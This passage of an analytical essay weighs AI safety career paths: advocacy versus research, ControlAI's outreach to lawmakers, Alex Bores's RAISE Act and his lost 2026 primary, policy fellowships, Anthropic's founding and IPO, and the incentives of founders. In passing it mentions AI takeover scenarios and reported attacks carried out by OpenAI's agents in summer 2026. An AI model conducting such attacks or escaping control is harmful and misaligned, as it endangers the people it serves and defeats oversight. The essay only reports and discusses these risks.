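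and researchers should be the majority if $d$ is above 1. For the 2025 division to be the best one, more than 72% of what an extra researcher adds would have to come from direct use, whatever the value of $m$. I.e. most of the research would have to work without advocates. That is believable for a team that designs tests with a government institute, but much less so for a think tank whose papers mainly recommend further research.

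Research can also win people over. Readers of Green-Lowe's series thought that research had been essential to the success of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might get out of control, which Vice President Vance read. Green-Lowe replied that the scenario was an advocacy document, with the research on a separate page for readers who wanted more. One reader also argued that a scientist like Yoshua Bengio has more influence than many professional advocates combined, and that good research might persuade another such scientist. This seems a fair reason to keep funding some research that no advocate has asked for, although Green-Lowe doubted that a tenth famous scientist would add much.

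### Objections to hiring more advocates

Even if advocates are scarce, it's hard to know which ones are good. A fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, who had worked at CAIP, told Green-Lowe he found political advocacy unpromising in general. Another sceptic said outsiders can't tell whether a group is making progress or offending the people it meets.

Feedback is slow and depends heavily on luck. Green-Lowe gives the example of a patients' rights bill that Congress was seriously considering in the summer of 2001 but dropped after the September 11 attacks, whereas President Bush's tax cuts had passed earlier that year. He concludes that a campaign can fail without making a mistake. By the same reasoning, a campaign can succeed despite bad methods, so advocates may learn little from winning. They see immediately how a staffer reacts to an argument, but this teaches them what staffers like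 to hear, which may not be what changes votes.

Policy research also gets weak feedback, because citations don't show whether a paper improved a law. This is a reason to expand either kind of work gradually, but not much of a reason to prefer research.

Another objection is that the field should settle on good policies before it campaigns for any. Congress rarely repeals a law completely, so a bad one could last for decades. In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thought it was unclear even whether speeding up AI was good or bad, but by 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* discusses two people who still worry about acting too soon. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but expects hasty rules to lock in the wrong approach. Ngo has warned that raising the alarm without concrete proposals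 can push people into racing to build AI themselves.

The essay replies to Ngo that concrete proposals now exist. It replies to Ball that if AI has about an even chance of taking over, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a flawed law. The disagreement with Ball is mainly about how large the risk is, and better advocates or policy papers may not resolve it. Green-Lowe thinks modest rules would be worth having in any case, such as requiring a company to get a second opinion before it releases a very expensive model.

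Advocacy can also turn an issue partisan. One reader of the series thought safety advocates had created lasting Republican opposition just by persuading the Biden administration to adopt some of their ideas. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was weaker than that, but agreed that advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties.

In May 2025, he estimated that a bill with overwhelming support might produce working regulations by October 2027. If advocates first had to build a mass movement, he expected companies to start changing their behaviour in about 2030. On this timetable, newly trained advocates would probably be too late if superintelligence arrives by 2028, unless a crisis makes Congress move faster.

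Congress may now be under that sort of pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI was urging members to act, and its stated strategy included lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. When a large company supports a law, much depends on the wording, so people who can draft a bill and spot its loopholes become more valuable, as do advocates who already know the staff on the relevant committees. Someone who started retraining that month would probably be too late for the first round of negotiations.

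### What ControlAI's meetings have achieved

The most detailed recent evidence about advocates comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its staff contact lawmakers they have never met, brief them on the risk of extinction, and ask them to publicly support binding rules. In Britain, it started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By May 2026, 125 members of the Westminster and devolved parliaments had signed its statement. About half of the politicians it met who weren't already supporters signed after the meeting.

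lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared this with eight other British campaigns and judged it one of the fastest and most efficient. The author and a co-author belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. The table shows four of the nine campaigns. The last column divides the number of supporters by the years of parliamentary staff time, using the middle of each range.

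| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Signatures per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | about 5.5 years | 1–2 | 30 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | about 12 months | 3–5 | 22 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 8 |

ControlAI did about as well per staff-year as Zero Hour, which had many volunteers and a much more familiar cause. The Big Ask had the lowest rate, but it was the one that led to a major law, the Climate Change Act of 2008. Its supporters had only signed a parliamentary motion, which takes little commitment. The number of signatures is therefore a poor predictor of whether a campaign will change the law.

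ControlAI's supporters have taken part in two debates in the House of Lords, and one supporter proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Parliament had not considered the amendment by May 2026. Over roughly the same period, lgonza found records of 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers are easier to meet than ministers but have much less power over what becomes law.

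In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 ControlAI staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices in about nine months. That is many more meetings per person than CAIP managed, although CAIP's staff also drafted bills and wrote reports. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries by March 2026, and fewer than 15 people had produced its 2025 results. So a small team can reach many politicians even without good connections, but it's less clear that it can get a law passed.

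*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. It is hard to know how much of that increase is due to advocates, because AI also became far more capable in those years. The essay, whose author runs a think tank that briefs officials, concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than all civil society groups combined. But in the author's meetings, officials who had heard of Mythos mostly did not think beyond hacking and often asked whether it was hype. That suggests the role of advocates is to explain the events that get politicians' attention.

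### A broader public coalition

Private meetings have limited effect if politicians think voters don't care. In spring 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field should ally with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, data centres and their children's use of chatbots. A San Francisco protest that March against the race to build AI had drawn a couple of hundred people at most. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, said that people concerned about AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence without allies. In a 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, so a campaign on extinction alone would start with few supporters.

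Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes the idea. He expects that a coalition trying to address everyone's concerns would drop extinction risk, because popular demands such as a ban on new data centres don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks the field's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both.

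There is some evidence for his second worry. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement, and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman later said he regretted the language. The first worry depends on who negotiates when a bill is being written. A coalition could press Congress while a few specialists make sure the text covers the most severe risks, but the other members would have to accept that arrangement, and they might have different priorities.

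Building such a coalition requires different people from those Green-Lowe wanted to retrain. Sherman told Transformer that the movement needs ordinary people who talk to their own communities, because an AI safety researcher would sound like a stranger speaking a foreign language. Existing training supplies few such people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy work and reported a need for experienced political operators, whose skills are hard to learn from reading. A union organiser or former congressional aide would often give up less by learning the basics of AI than a good policy researcher would by learning to organise. The field could therefore substantially increase its number of advocates without moving many of its 200 researchers into advocacy.

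## An engineer in electoral politics: Alex Bores

Alex Bores is the best-known person to move in the opposite direction, from technical work into politics. He worked as a data scientist, won a seat in the New York State Assembly and co-wrote one of the strictest AI laws in the United States. In June 2026 he lost a Democratic primary for the US House of Representatives in which groups with ties to rival AI companies spent about $27 million.

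### From Palantir to the Assembly

Bores had some political experience before he became an engineer. As a teenager he helped residents with their problems at a New York City councilwoman's office, and as a student he won a seat on Cornell University's board of trustees. His first degree was in industrial relations and economics. He later took a master's in computer science at Georgia Tech, specialising in machine learning.

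In 2014 he joined Palantir, which sells data analysis software to companies and governments. One of his projects helped the Justice Department investigate pharmacies that overprescribed opioids. He left in 2019. He said he was concerned about Palantir's work on immigration enforcement (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

After working at two smaller technology companies, he ran for the Assembly in 2022 on a platform that included affordability and renewable energy. The legislature passed his AI bill in June 2025, a little over three years after he entered the race. That delay matters to anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years, especially since many first-time candidates lose and many bills never pass.

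### The RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies only to the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), each company must publish a yearly framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that could injure more than 50 people, for example if an AI system caused a nuclear meltdown or designed a new virus. Companies must also disclose a serious safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it, and New York's attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements.

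Bores wrote the bill with state senator Andrew Gounardes. They originally wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, but cut these to $1 million and $3 million to bring the bill closer to a similar California law. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on weakening the bill considerably before she signed it in December 2025.

The version she signed mainly requires companies to disclose information, so its effect depends on whether anyone acts on it. It also adds less because California had already put similar duties on the same companies. President Trump has proposed a national framework that would stop states from making their own AI rules. If Congress adopted it, the RAISE Act would lose its force, which gave Bores a good reason to want a seat in Congress.

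### The campaign and the money

In October 2025, Bores announced his candidacy for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that whoever wins the party's primary is almost certain to win the seat.

In November, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Leading the Future announced that it would campaign against Bores. It is a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with the candidates they support. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. It says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. A strategist working with Bores thought the group wanted to frighten members of Congress out of regulating AI.

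A rival network, Public First, defended Bores. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the network, helped set it up to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm but said the money could not be used in federal elections. Carson said the organisation had already raised $30 million from other sources. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million to help Bores.

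Most of the support for Bores came late. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, based on Federal Election Commission filings, showed $5.5 million for him and $4.2 million against him. By the end, his supporters had spent $19.4 million and Leading the Future $8.15 million, according to Transformer figures cited by AIChief. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) attributes about $15 million of the support to Public First.

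Reported spending totals vary a little. Fortune (2026) gives $27 million, which fits Transformer's figures, while WYSU (2026), a public radio station, gives more than $29 million for AI and technology groups together. Leading the Future put the support for Bores at $21 million, which would explain the higher total. On any of these counts, his supporters outspent Leading the Future by about two to one or more.

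| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Others | 2,187 | 2.0% |

The groups supporting Bores spent about $515 for each vote he received. It's hard to say what difference this made. In two polls by one firm, he rose from 11% around the end of February to 26% in mid-May, but another firm had him at 19% in March and 21% in May. He gained supporters at some point, but he was campaigning throughout, and the attacks on him made him nationally known.

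The winner, Micah Lasher, is also a member of the Assembly. He had supported the RAISE Act and, like Bores, campaigned on AI safety. When a New Yorker journalist asked Bores, he could not name a policy on which they disagreed. Before the vote, Carson told Brown and colleagues "We win either way" and said that Lasher was also very good on AI.

### What technical training contributed

Bores's training probably helped him most with writing the law. Someone who has built data systems can better judge what a company can reasonably record and report within 72 hours, and can more easily notice when a lobbyist exaggerates the difficulty. His training also made him a credible authority on AI, and Time magazine put him on its 2025 list of the most influential people in the field.

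But a legislator can write such a law without being an engineer. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's similar law, is a lawyer, and legislators can get technical advice from staff and outside experts. Bores's training may have made the RAISE Act better, or made him more willing to take on the subject, but New York might have had such a law even if he weren't an engineer.

His technical career was also partly a liability. Palantir's immigration work is unpopular with many Democrats, and his years at the company complicated his criticism of immigration enforcement, even though he says he left over that work.

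Bores's training did little to win him the votes and allies he lacked. Lasher had worked for both Nadler and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Both endorsed him, as did Hochul. So did many of the district's influential Democratic clubs, according to *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026). Bores had allies too, including the city's main teachers' union and Carolyn Maloney, who used to represent part of the district. But as of February, only 12% of his campaign contributions had come from inside the district. In June, Lasher won comfortably on the Upper West Side and did surprisingly well on the Upper East Side, which Bores represents in the Assembly.

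Bores also had no control over who spent money on his behalf. The $19.4 million his supporters spent was more than five times what his own campaign had raised by 3 June, and he could not legally coordinate the message with them. Schlossberg said Bores was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and other rivals called him a pawn of the companies. A group funded by teachers' unions and others entered the race late to draw attention to the industry money against him, but by then much of the news about his campaign was about the fight between the companies. After winning, Lasher told the two companies that he would not be taking his cues from either of them.

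A candidate known for regulating AI is likely to attract this sort of money whether or not they want it. An engineer who runs a similar campaign will therefore probably spend much of it answering questions about their backers, which requires political skill more than knowledge of AI.

### The November results

The attack on Bores was meant partly as a warning to other politicians, so its effect depends on what they concluded from it. Leading the Future could point out that Bores had lost, but he had lost to another supporter of his law. The next day, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the primaries had hardly silenced candidates who wanted AI safety rules.

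The general election made the warning less convincing. Stan reports that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. The most they spent on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million behind the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future launched in 2025 with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

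The broader figures should be read with care because they combine AI with cryptocurrency. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by 4 November. AI groups accounted for less than a third of the $250 million in her title, and most of the rest came from cryptocurrency groups, whose main interest was their own industry.

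These losses were also due in large part to a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs in the closest races lost, including those supported by Public First, the network that wants stronger safety rules. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI policy, those Republicans should have done better than the ones Leading the Future supported, but these results don't show that.

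The votes on data centres are more direct evidence of public feeling about AI. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about them contributed to Democratic victories. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or effect on electricity bills without having a view on whether companies should test models for dangerous abilities. A candidate who knows a lot about AI would still have to connect the two issues.

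Super PACs' claims about their own success are even less informative. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, said it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Anyone judging whether political spending on AI safety works should exclude races that the candidate would have won anyway.

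### How little one race can show

Bores lost by 4,303 votes. If 2,152 of Lasher's voters, or 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen Bores instead, he would have won. People would now cite him as proof that engineers should run for office, even though his abilities and decisions would have been the same.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much to learn from the result. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that candidates like Bores win 10% of such races or 40% of them. They lose 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, so after one loss the probability of the first case is

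$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6.$$

The loss has raised it only from 50% to 60%. His close second place in a field of eight is some reason for an even smaller increase.

It's also unclear which candidates are like Bores. He had already won an Assembly seat and had a law to campaign on, and groups on both sides spent millions because of that law. A machine learning researcher with no political experience would probably do worse. Other engineers must also have run for state legislatures and lost without anyone in AI safety noticing, and a fair estimate of the success rate would include them.

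Winning isn't the only thing that matters, either. The value of a run depends on how much better the candidate would be than whoever would otherwise hold the seat. If $p$ is the chance that running changes who wins, $v_c$ the value of the candidate in office and $v_o$ the value of the alternative, then

$$\text{expected gain} = p(v_c - v_o) + e - c,$$

where $e$ is the effect of the campaign itself, good or bad, and $c$ is what the candidate would have achieved with the same time.

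Suppose that having Bores in Congress would be worth 10 and having Lasher there would be worth 8 (the numbers are invented). A 40% chance of winning then adds 0.8, while a 10% chance against an opponent who would do nothing about AI risk adds 1. An engineer might therefore do slightly more good as an outsider running against a hostile candidate than as a favourite in a district where every serious candidate favours regulation.

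The gap between Bores and Lasher could be larger than this suggests. Even if they voted the same way on every bill, Bores might draft better bills, question company executives more effectively or persuade colleagues who trusted his knowledge. But Lasher could narrow the gap by hiring a technical adviser.

The campaign's side effects are even harder to estimate. The campaign made AI regulation a national news story and showed that a candidate could finish a close second despite millions of dollars in attack ads. It may also have strengthened the impression that AI safety is one company's business interest. As for $c$, Bores kept his Assembly seat while he campaigned, and in June the legislature passed a bill he had co-sponsored that would require checks on orders for synthetic DNA, to make it harder to build dangerous pathogens. He may have had more ways to reduce risk in state politics than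 he would have had as a first-term member of Congress.

### Technical people on government staffs

Someone with technical skills can also influence the law by working for a politician. In the United States, the TechCongress fellowship has placed computer scientists, engineers and other technologists with members and committees of Congress since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship that places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Both support their fellows financially, so an office can get an expert without paying the full salary.

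These jobs use what Bores's training did contribute. A fellow can help draft a bill, check a company's claims about its own tests and explain to colleagues how a model works, while the elected member supplies the votes and alliances. Small pieces of technical knowledge can matter. By one account, an influential policymaker became more willing to restrict the release of some models after learning that fine-tuning a model (training it a little further, for instance to remove safeguards) takes only a small fraction of the computing power needed to build it.

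Staff also have far more time to explain such things than outside advocates do. A fellow who spends half of each 40-hour week on AI for 45 weeks gives it 900 hours, while Green-Lowe guessed that an average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year for the subject. The member may still ignore the advice, and a fellow can easily end up in an office with no influence over AI, so the choice of office probably matters a lot.

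Placement counts for these programmes, like the ones MATS publishes for its alumni, wouldn't show what would have happened without the programme. They also wouldn't distinguish a fellow who stays in government for ten years from one who leaves after one year.

Using outside money to pay for government staff raises a milder version of the problem Bores had with his supporters. Open Philanthropy funded much of Horizon's early work, and critics objected that a donor with strong views about AI was paying for people who advise the government on it. Fellows answer to the office they work in, and their funder does not choose the bills they work on. But they can expect questions about the money, especially when they argue for something the funder also wants.

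For most engineers, a staff job looks like the better choice. An election has one winner, and few engineers have the skills to win one. Many more could advise a committee well, and those who dislike it can return to research after a year. Bores may be an exception, because few people both understand AI and can win elections. If he took a staff job that many other engineers could do, the field would lose more than it gained.

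### What policy employers find missing

Technical skill isn't enough for a staff job either, although people who encourage engineers to move into policy often say that most of these jobs require little political background. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that the main gap in candidates for policy jobs was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Employers thought that people learn much of this only by doing the work, including how to time a proposal and build relationships in both parties.

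Candidates also need to explain technical matters to non-experts, because policy work consists largely of meetings, memos and briefings. Researchers used to writing for other researchers may find this difficult. An official with five minutes before a hearing needs to know what a test result means for their decision, and probably doesn't need to know how the test works.

Third, employers looked for people who could accept partial wins, keep going through frustrating processes and get on with people who disagree. They thought these social skills separated successful candidates from others who were equally good at analysis. The RAISE Act is a fairly clear example of accepting a partial win. Its sponsors gave up 90% of the fines they had asked for and still got a law that makes companies report serious incidents. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may find such a compromise hard to accept,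 and will sometimes be right to refuse it. Judging when to refuse takes political experience as well as a view about the risk.

Most of MATS's 23 interviews concerned technical work and few were with policy employers, so all of these findings may come from a handful of people. They do fit the experience of Bores, who had worked in a council office and with federal agencies before he tried to write a law. Employers in other countries, or in agencies that mainly need people to test models, might rank the gaps differently.

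The employers recommended placing trainees directly in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which they considered far more valuable than having them write policy projects on their own. Teichman, the interviewer, commented that there was demand for people who know both AI safety and how an organisation works, and who can turn a general idea into government action. A research fellowship could offer such placements to participants who explain their work unusually well, perhaps for a few months with a committee before they commit to a career in research or politics.

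## Founders: the largest bets and the dispute over whether more are needed

Most researchers and congressional fellows join an organisation that somebody else started. The largest one founded in the name of AI safety is Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees started in 2021. Its initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, nearly 14 times as much as a year earlier. Each founder planned to sell about $250 million of shares and keep more than $17 billion.

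Anthropic has clearly succeeded as a business, but people disagree about whether it has made AI safer. A company this large could do more good or harm than all the small AI safety organisations put together.

### Why safety researchers founded an AI company

Anthropic's founders thought safety research needed the most capable models. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also don't work on small models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge and correct its own answers by a written list of principles. Researchers need to see how such methods change as models grow, and if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because this research could bring dangerous technology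 sooner. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began releasing models after other companies had narrowed the gap.

The founders also thought that a successful company could change how its competitors behave, which Dario Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff, but it's his own account and he doesn't name the practices.

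Outsiders can check a more recent case. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic may have set the example, although the attacks by OpenAI's agents that summer had already given everyone a reason to want inspectors. Embedded evaluators also slightly weaken the founders' first argument, because outsiders who can study the best models from inside a company don't need a company of their own. But they do need a company that lets them in, and the founders couldn't have counted on that in 2021.

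### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Amodei says a race to the top works better for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Some people think that makes the whole strategy a mistake. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) makes a general case against racing for the sake of safety, although it criticizes an older plan. Around 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hoped to build a "Friendly AI", powerful enough to change the world and designed to act in humanity's interest.

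Dai argues that this would have been a bad plan even if alignment had been easy. A small team could never have been confident it had found every hidden problem, so it would have had to either leave the system off, which made the plan pointless, or take a reckless gamble by turning it on. Success would have given a few people enormous power, which most of the world would not have agreed to. Dai also thinks the plan inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race and made it harder for advocates of a pause to get attention.

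One commenter doubted the last point. They thought that talking loudly about superintelligence probably did draw people into building it, but that MIRI could have done that without planning to build anything itself. They also expected any other project to have much the same faults, so a list of them didn't show that the plan was worse than the alternatives. Dai preferred to slow AI down and use the time to make people wiser or more intelligent, but the commenter didn't think anyone could delay AI for long enough.

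Dai does not name Anthropic in his post, but he writes that many of the arguments still apply to the companies now in the race. The argument about small teams seems weaker for Anthropic, which is far larger than MIRI was and publishes reports on the risks of its models, so outsiders may notice what it misses. The arguments about power and consent seem at least as strong. Dai has said he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk.

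How much Anthropic has sped up AI depends on what would have happened without it. Its founders had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, and if they had stayed, they would probably have kept improving OpenAI's models. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after writing his career guide, argues that progress would slow only slightly if everyone worried about the risk left the industry, because others would fill the gap. One of Anthropic's first investors thinks its founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere.

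These arguments were stronger when Anthropic was behind its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is now winning the race that Amodei warns about. A leader is harder to replace than a follower, so without Anthropic the best models today would presumably be somewhat weaker, though nobody knows by how much.

Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes two camps. One thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, and the other thinks nobody should race. Amodei denies that he wants to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI, but Anthropic's prospectus for investors is hard to reconcile with his denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, that Anthropic expects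 to lose to its rivals otherwise, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. In September, Amodei had written that companies should pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic has since made a small exception to its condition for slowing down by adopting its 14-day waiting period without waiting for other companies.

Public shareholders could make this worse. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) expects the pressure for profits to test the company's founding commitment. Mowshowitz thinks, though, that the founders will largely keep control through a special class of share, and that with the employees' support they can overrule the trust that is supposed to hold the company to its mission. This protects Anthropic from its shareholders but leaves a lot to the judgement of its seven founders, which is close to what worried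 Dai about MIRI.

### Smaller organisations and the incubators

Most founders in AI risk work start much smaller organizations. METR and Apollo Research test AI companies' models, so they can influence those companies without competing with them. Goodfire is a start-up that does interpretability research, so it eventually has to find customers for what it learns.

Several incubators help people start organisations like these. Catalyze Impact helps would-be founders find partners, advice and early funding. Seldon Lab focuses on start-ups that make AI more secure. Constellation runs an incubator alongside its shared workspace, where founders can meet researchers and grantmakers. Ryan Kidd lists the most results for Halcyon Futures, which helped launch Goodfire and at least six other organisations, including Lucid Computing, which verifies where an AI system is running, and the AI Underwriting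 Company, which writes insurance standards for AI agents.

A list of launches has the same weakness as a list of placed alumni, because some of these founders would have gone ahead anyway. Kidd thinks introductions can make a difference. He says he would probably have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow without attending a workshop that Lightcone Infrastructure ran in the winter of 2021–22.

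People who lack such connections may not get into an incubator either. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that incubators and funders usually want founders with credibility in the field, which people usually gain through a research career. A good manager who has never done research may therefore never get the chance to found an organization.

### Kidd's argument for more founders

In November 2025, Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives founders and field-builders too little status and support compared with researchers. He called the essay "a lot of hot takes" with less evidence than he would like, and acknowledged an obvious conflict of interest because he is a founder and field-builder.

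His main reason is that founders multiply other people's work by recruiting, training and employing them. Applications from prospective MATS mentors were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and those from prospective fellows even faster, while the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of only 1.25. Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. The table shows what that would take.

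| Yearly growth | Size after eight years |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 6 times larger |
| 1.33 times | 10 times larger |
| 1.5 times | 26 times larger |
| 1.78 times | 100 times larger |

At its current growth rate, the field would narrowly miss even Kidd's lower target, but his figures don't show that a lack of founders is the cause. The technical organisations on McAleese's 2025 list averaged nine FTEs, so they could grow 1.25 times in a year by hiring two or three people each. Growing 1.5 times would take four or five hires each, which is a lot for a group of nine. New organisations would probably help with that, though the existing ones might manage it alone.

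Oliver Habryka similarly argued in the comments that someone who only wanted the field to grow should join a large organisation such as Anthropic or DeepMind, which can absorb many people, though he thought the consequences would be quite bad in many cases. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for safety research by starting a new organisation. Another commenter agreed, because an employer can usually replace a good employee with someone nearly as good, whereas a new organisation might never exist without its founder. But someone who starts a fifth company to test models for dangerous abilities may mostly hire people away from the other four.

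Kidd's second reason is that people who worry about AI seldom have the appetite for risk that founding requires. He thinks the people most alert to catastrophe tend to be sceptical, cautious and interested in theory, and that such people are rarely good at winning over investors or launching a product quickly. He gives no data for this, but it sounds plausible.

The third is that researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers. Kidd complains that the 80,000 Hours podcast mostly interviews founders who also do a lot of research, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back the growth of new organisations. He wants funders to invite proposals for new organisations and give examples of ones they would like to see. Still, about one in ten of MATS's earlier alumni became founders.

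Many of the founders Kidd admires, including Beth Barnes of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, work in research-heavy roles. He takes this as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige, but it could also mean that research experience makes people better founders. One commenter struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced founder, and thought junior people should usually work in the field first. Someone else asked whether Apollo had such a founder when it started.

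### What customers will pay for

Habryka also wants many more people to found organisations, but he thinks who they are matters much more. An ordinary start-up can begin with a poor understanding of its market, because customers will refuse to buy a bad product. In AI safety, the richest customers are the AI companies, and what they want to buy may not make AI safer. Founders therefore need their own view of how a disaster could happen. Habryka thinks they should develop and demonstrate that view by writing publicly or by working under someone who has done so.

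Without that, he expects many young founders to end up selling training environments to the large AI companies. These are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, and they can make models more capable even when the seller describes them as safety work. Habryka guessed that such businesses mostly make things worse, though he wasn't confident. One commenter disagreed and thought environments lower the risk if they teach models to lie less and respect security rules, especially if AI advances slowly enough for people to catch mistakes.

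Kidd knew of only two such start-ups from AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, so there would not be many yet, and offered to bet that far more would appear within one or two years. He also offered a five-year bet on how well Goodfire and the other organisations Halcyon helped would turn out. Bets like these would be more useful than most of the argument, as long as both sides trusted the judges.

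Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* makes the best case for seeking profit. Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, now runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in companies that make AI safer, so he has a financial interest in being right. He compares AI safety with cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that helps the internet economy because people won't buy things on websites they don't trust. His fund has invested in Lucid Computing, the AI Underwriting Company and Chimera Cybersecurity, which uses AI to protect small businesses from attacks.

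This works when the customer would suffer the harm. A small business will pay to avoid being hacked, and a company that uses AI agents will pay for insurance against their mistakes. Nobody has the same incentive to pay for a lower risk of human extinction, because everyone benefits whether or not they paid. Ralston concedes that markets alone are unlikely to prevent the worst dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human existence. A start-up can still help indirectly. Lucid's technology might one day let governments check that companies are keeping an agreement about where and how they run AI. Few customers would buy it for that purpose until a law or treaty required it, so a founder in that position depends on political work to create the market.

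Revenue makes a founder less dependent on a few grantmakers. But it also becomes the easiest measure of success, and a company can drift far from its original purpose while its revenue keeps growing.

### How a small chance of harm can reverse the case

Another commenter on Kidd's essay argued that founders in AI safety should be cautious, unlike the founders investors usually favor. An investor can't lose more than the money they put in, so it makes sense to back many risky companies and hope that one becomes enormous. There is no such limit on the harm that someone trying to reduce AI risk can do, so a wider spread of outcomes isn't good in itself. The invented figures below show how the two can disagree about the same start-up.

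| Outcome | Probability | Effect on AI risk work | Investor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes without achieving anything | 70% | 0 | –$1 million |
| Fairly useful | 20% | +10 | $1 million |
| Very useful | 8% | +50 | $20 million |
| Makes dangerous AI arrive sooner | 2% | –200 | $50 million |

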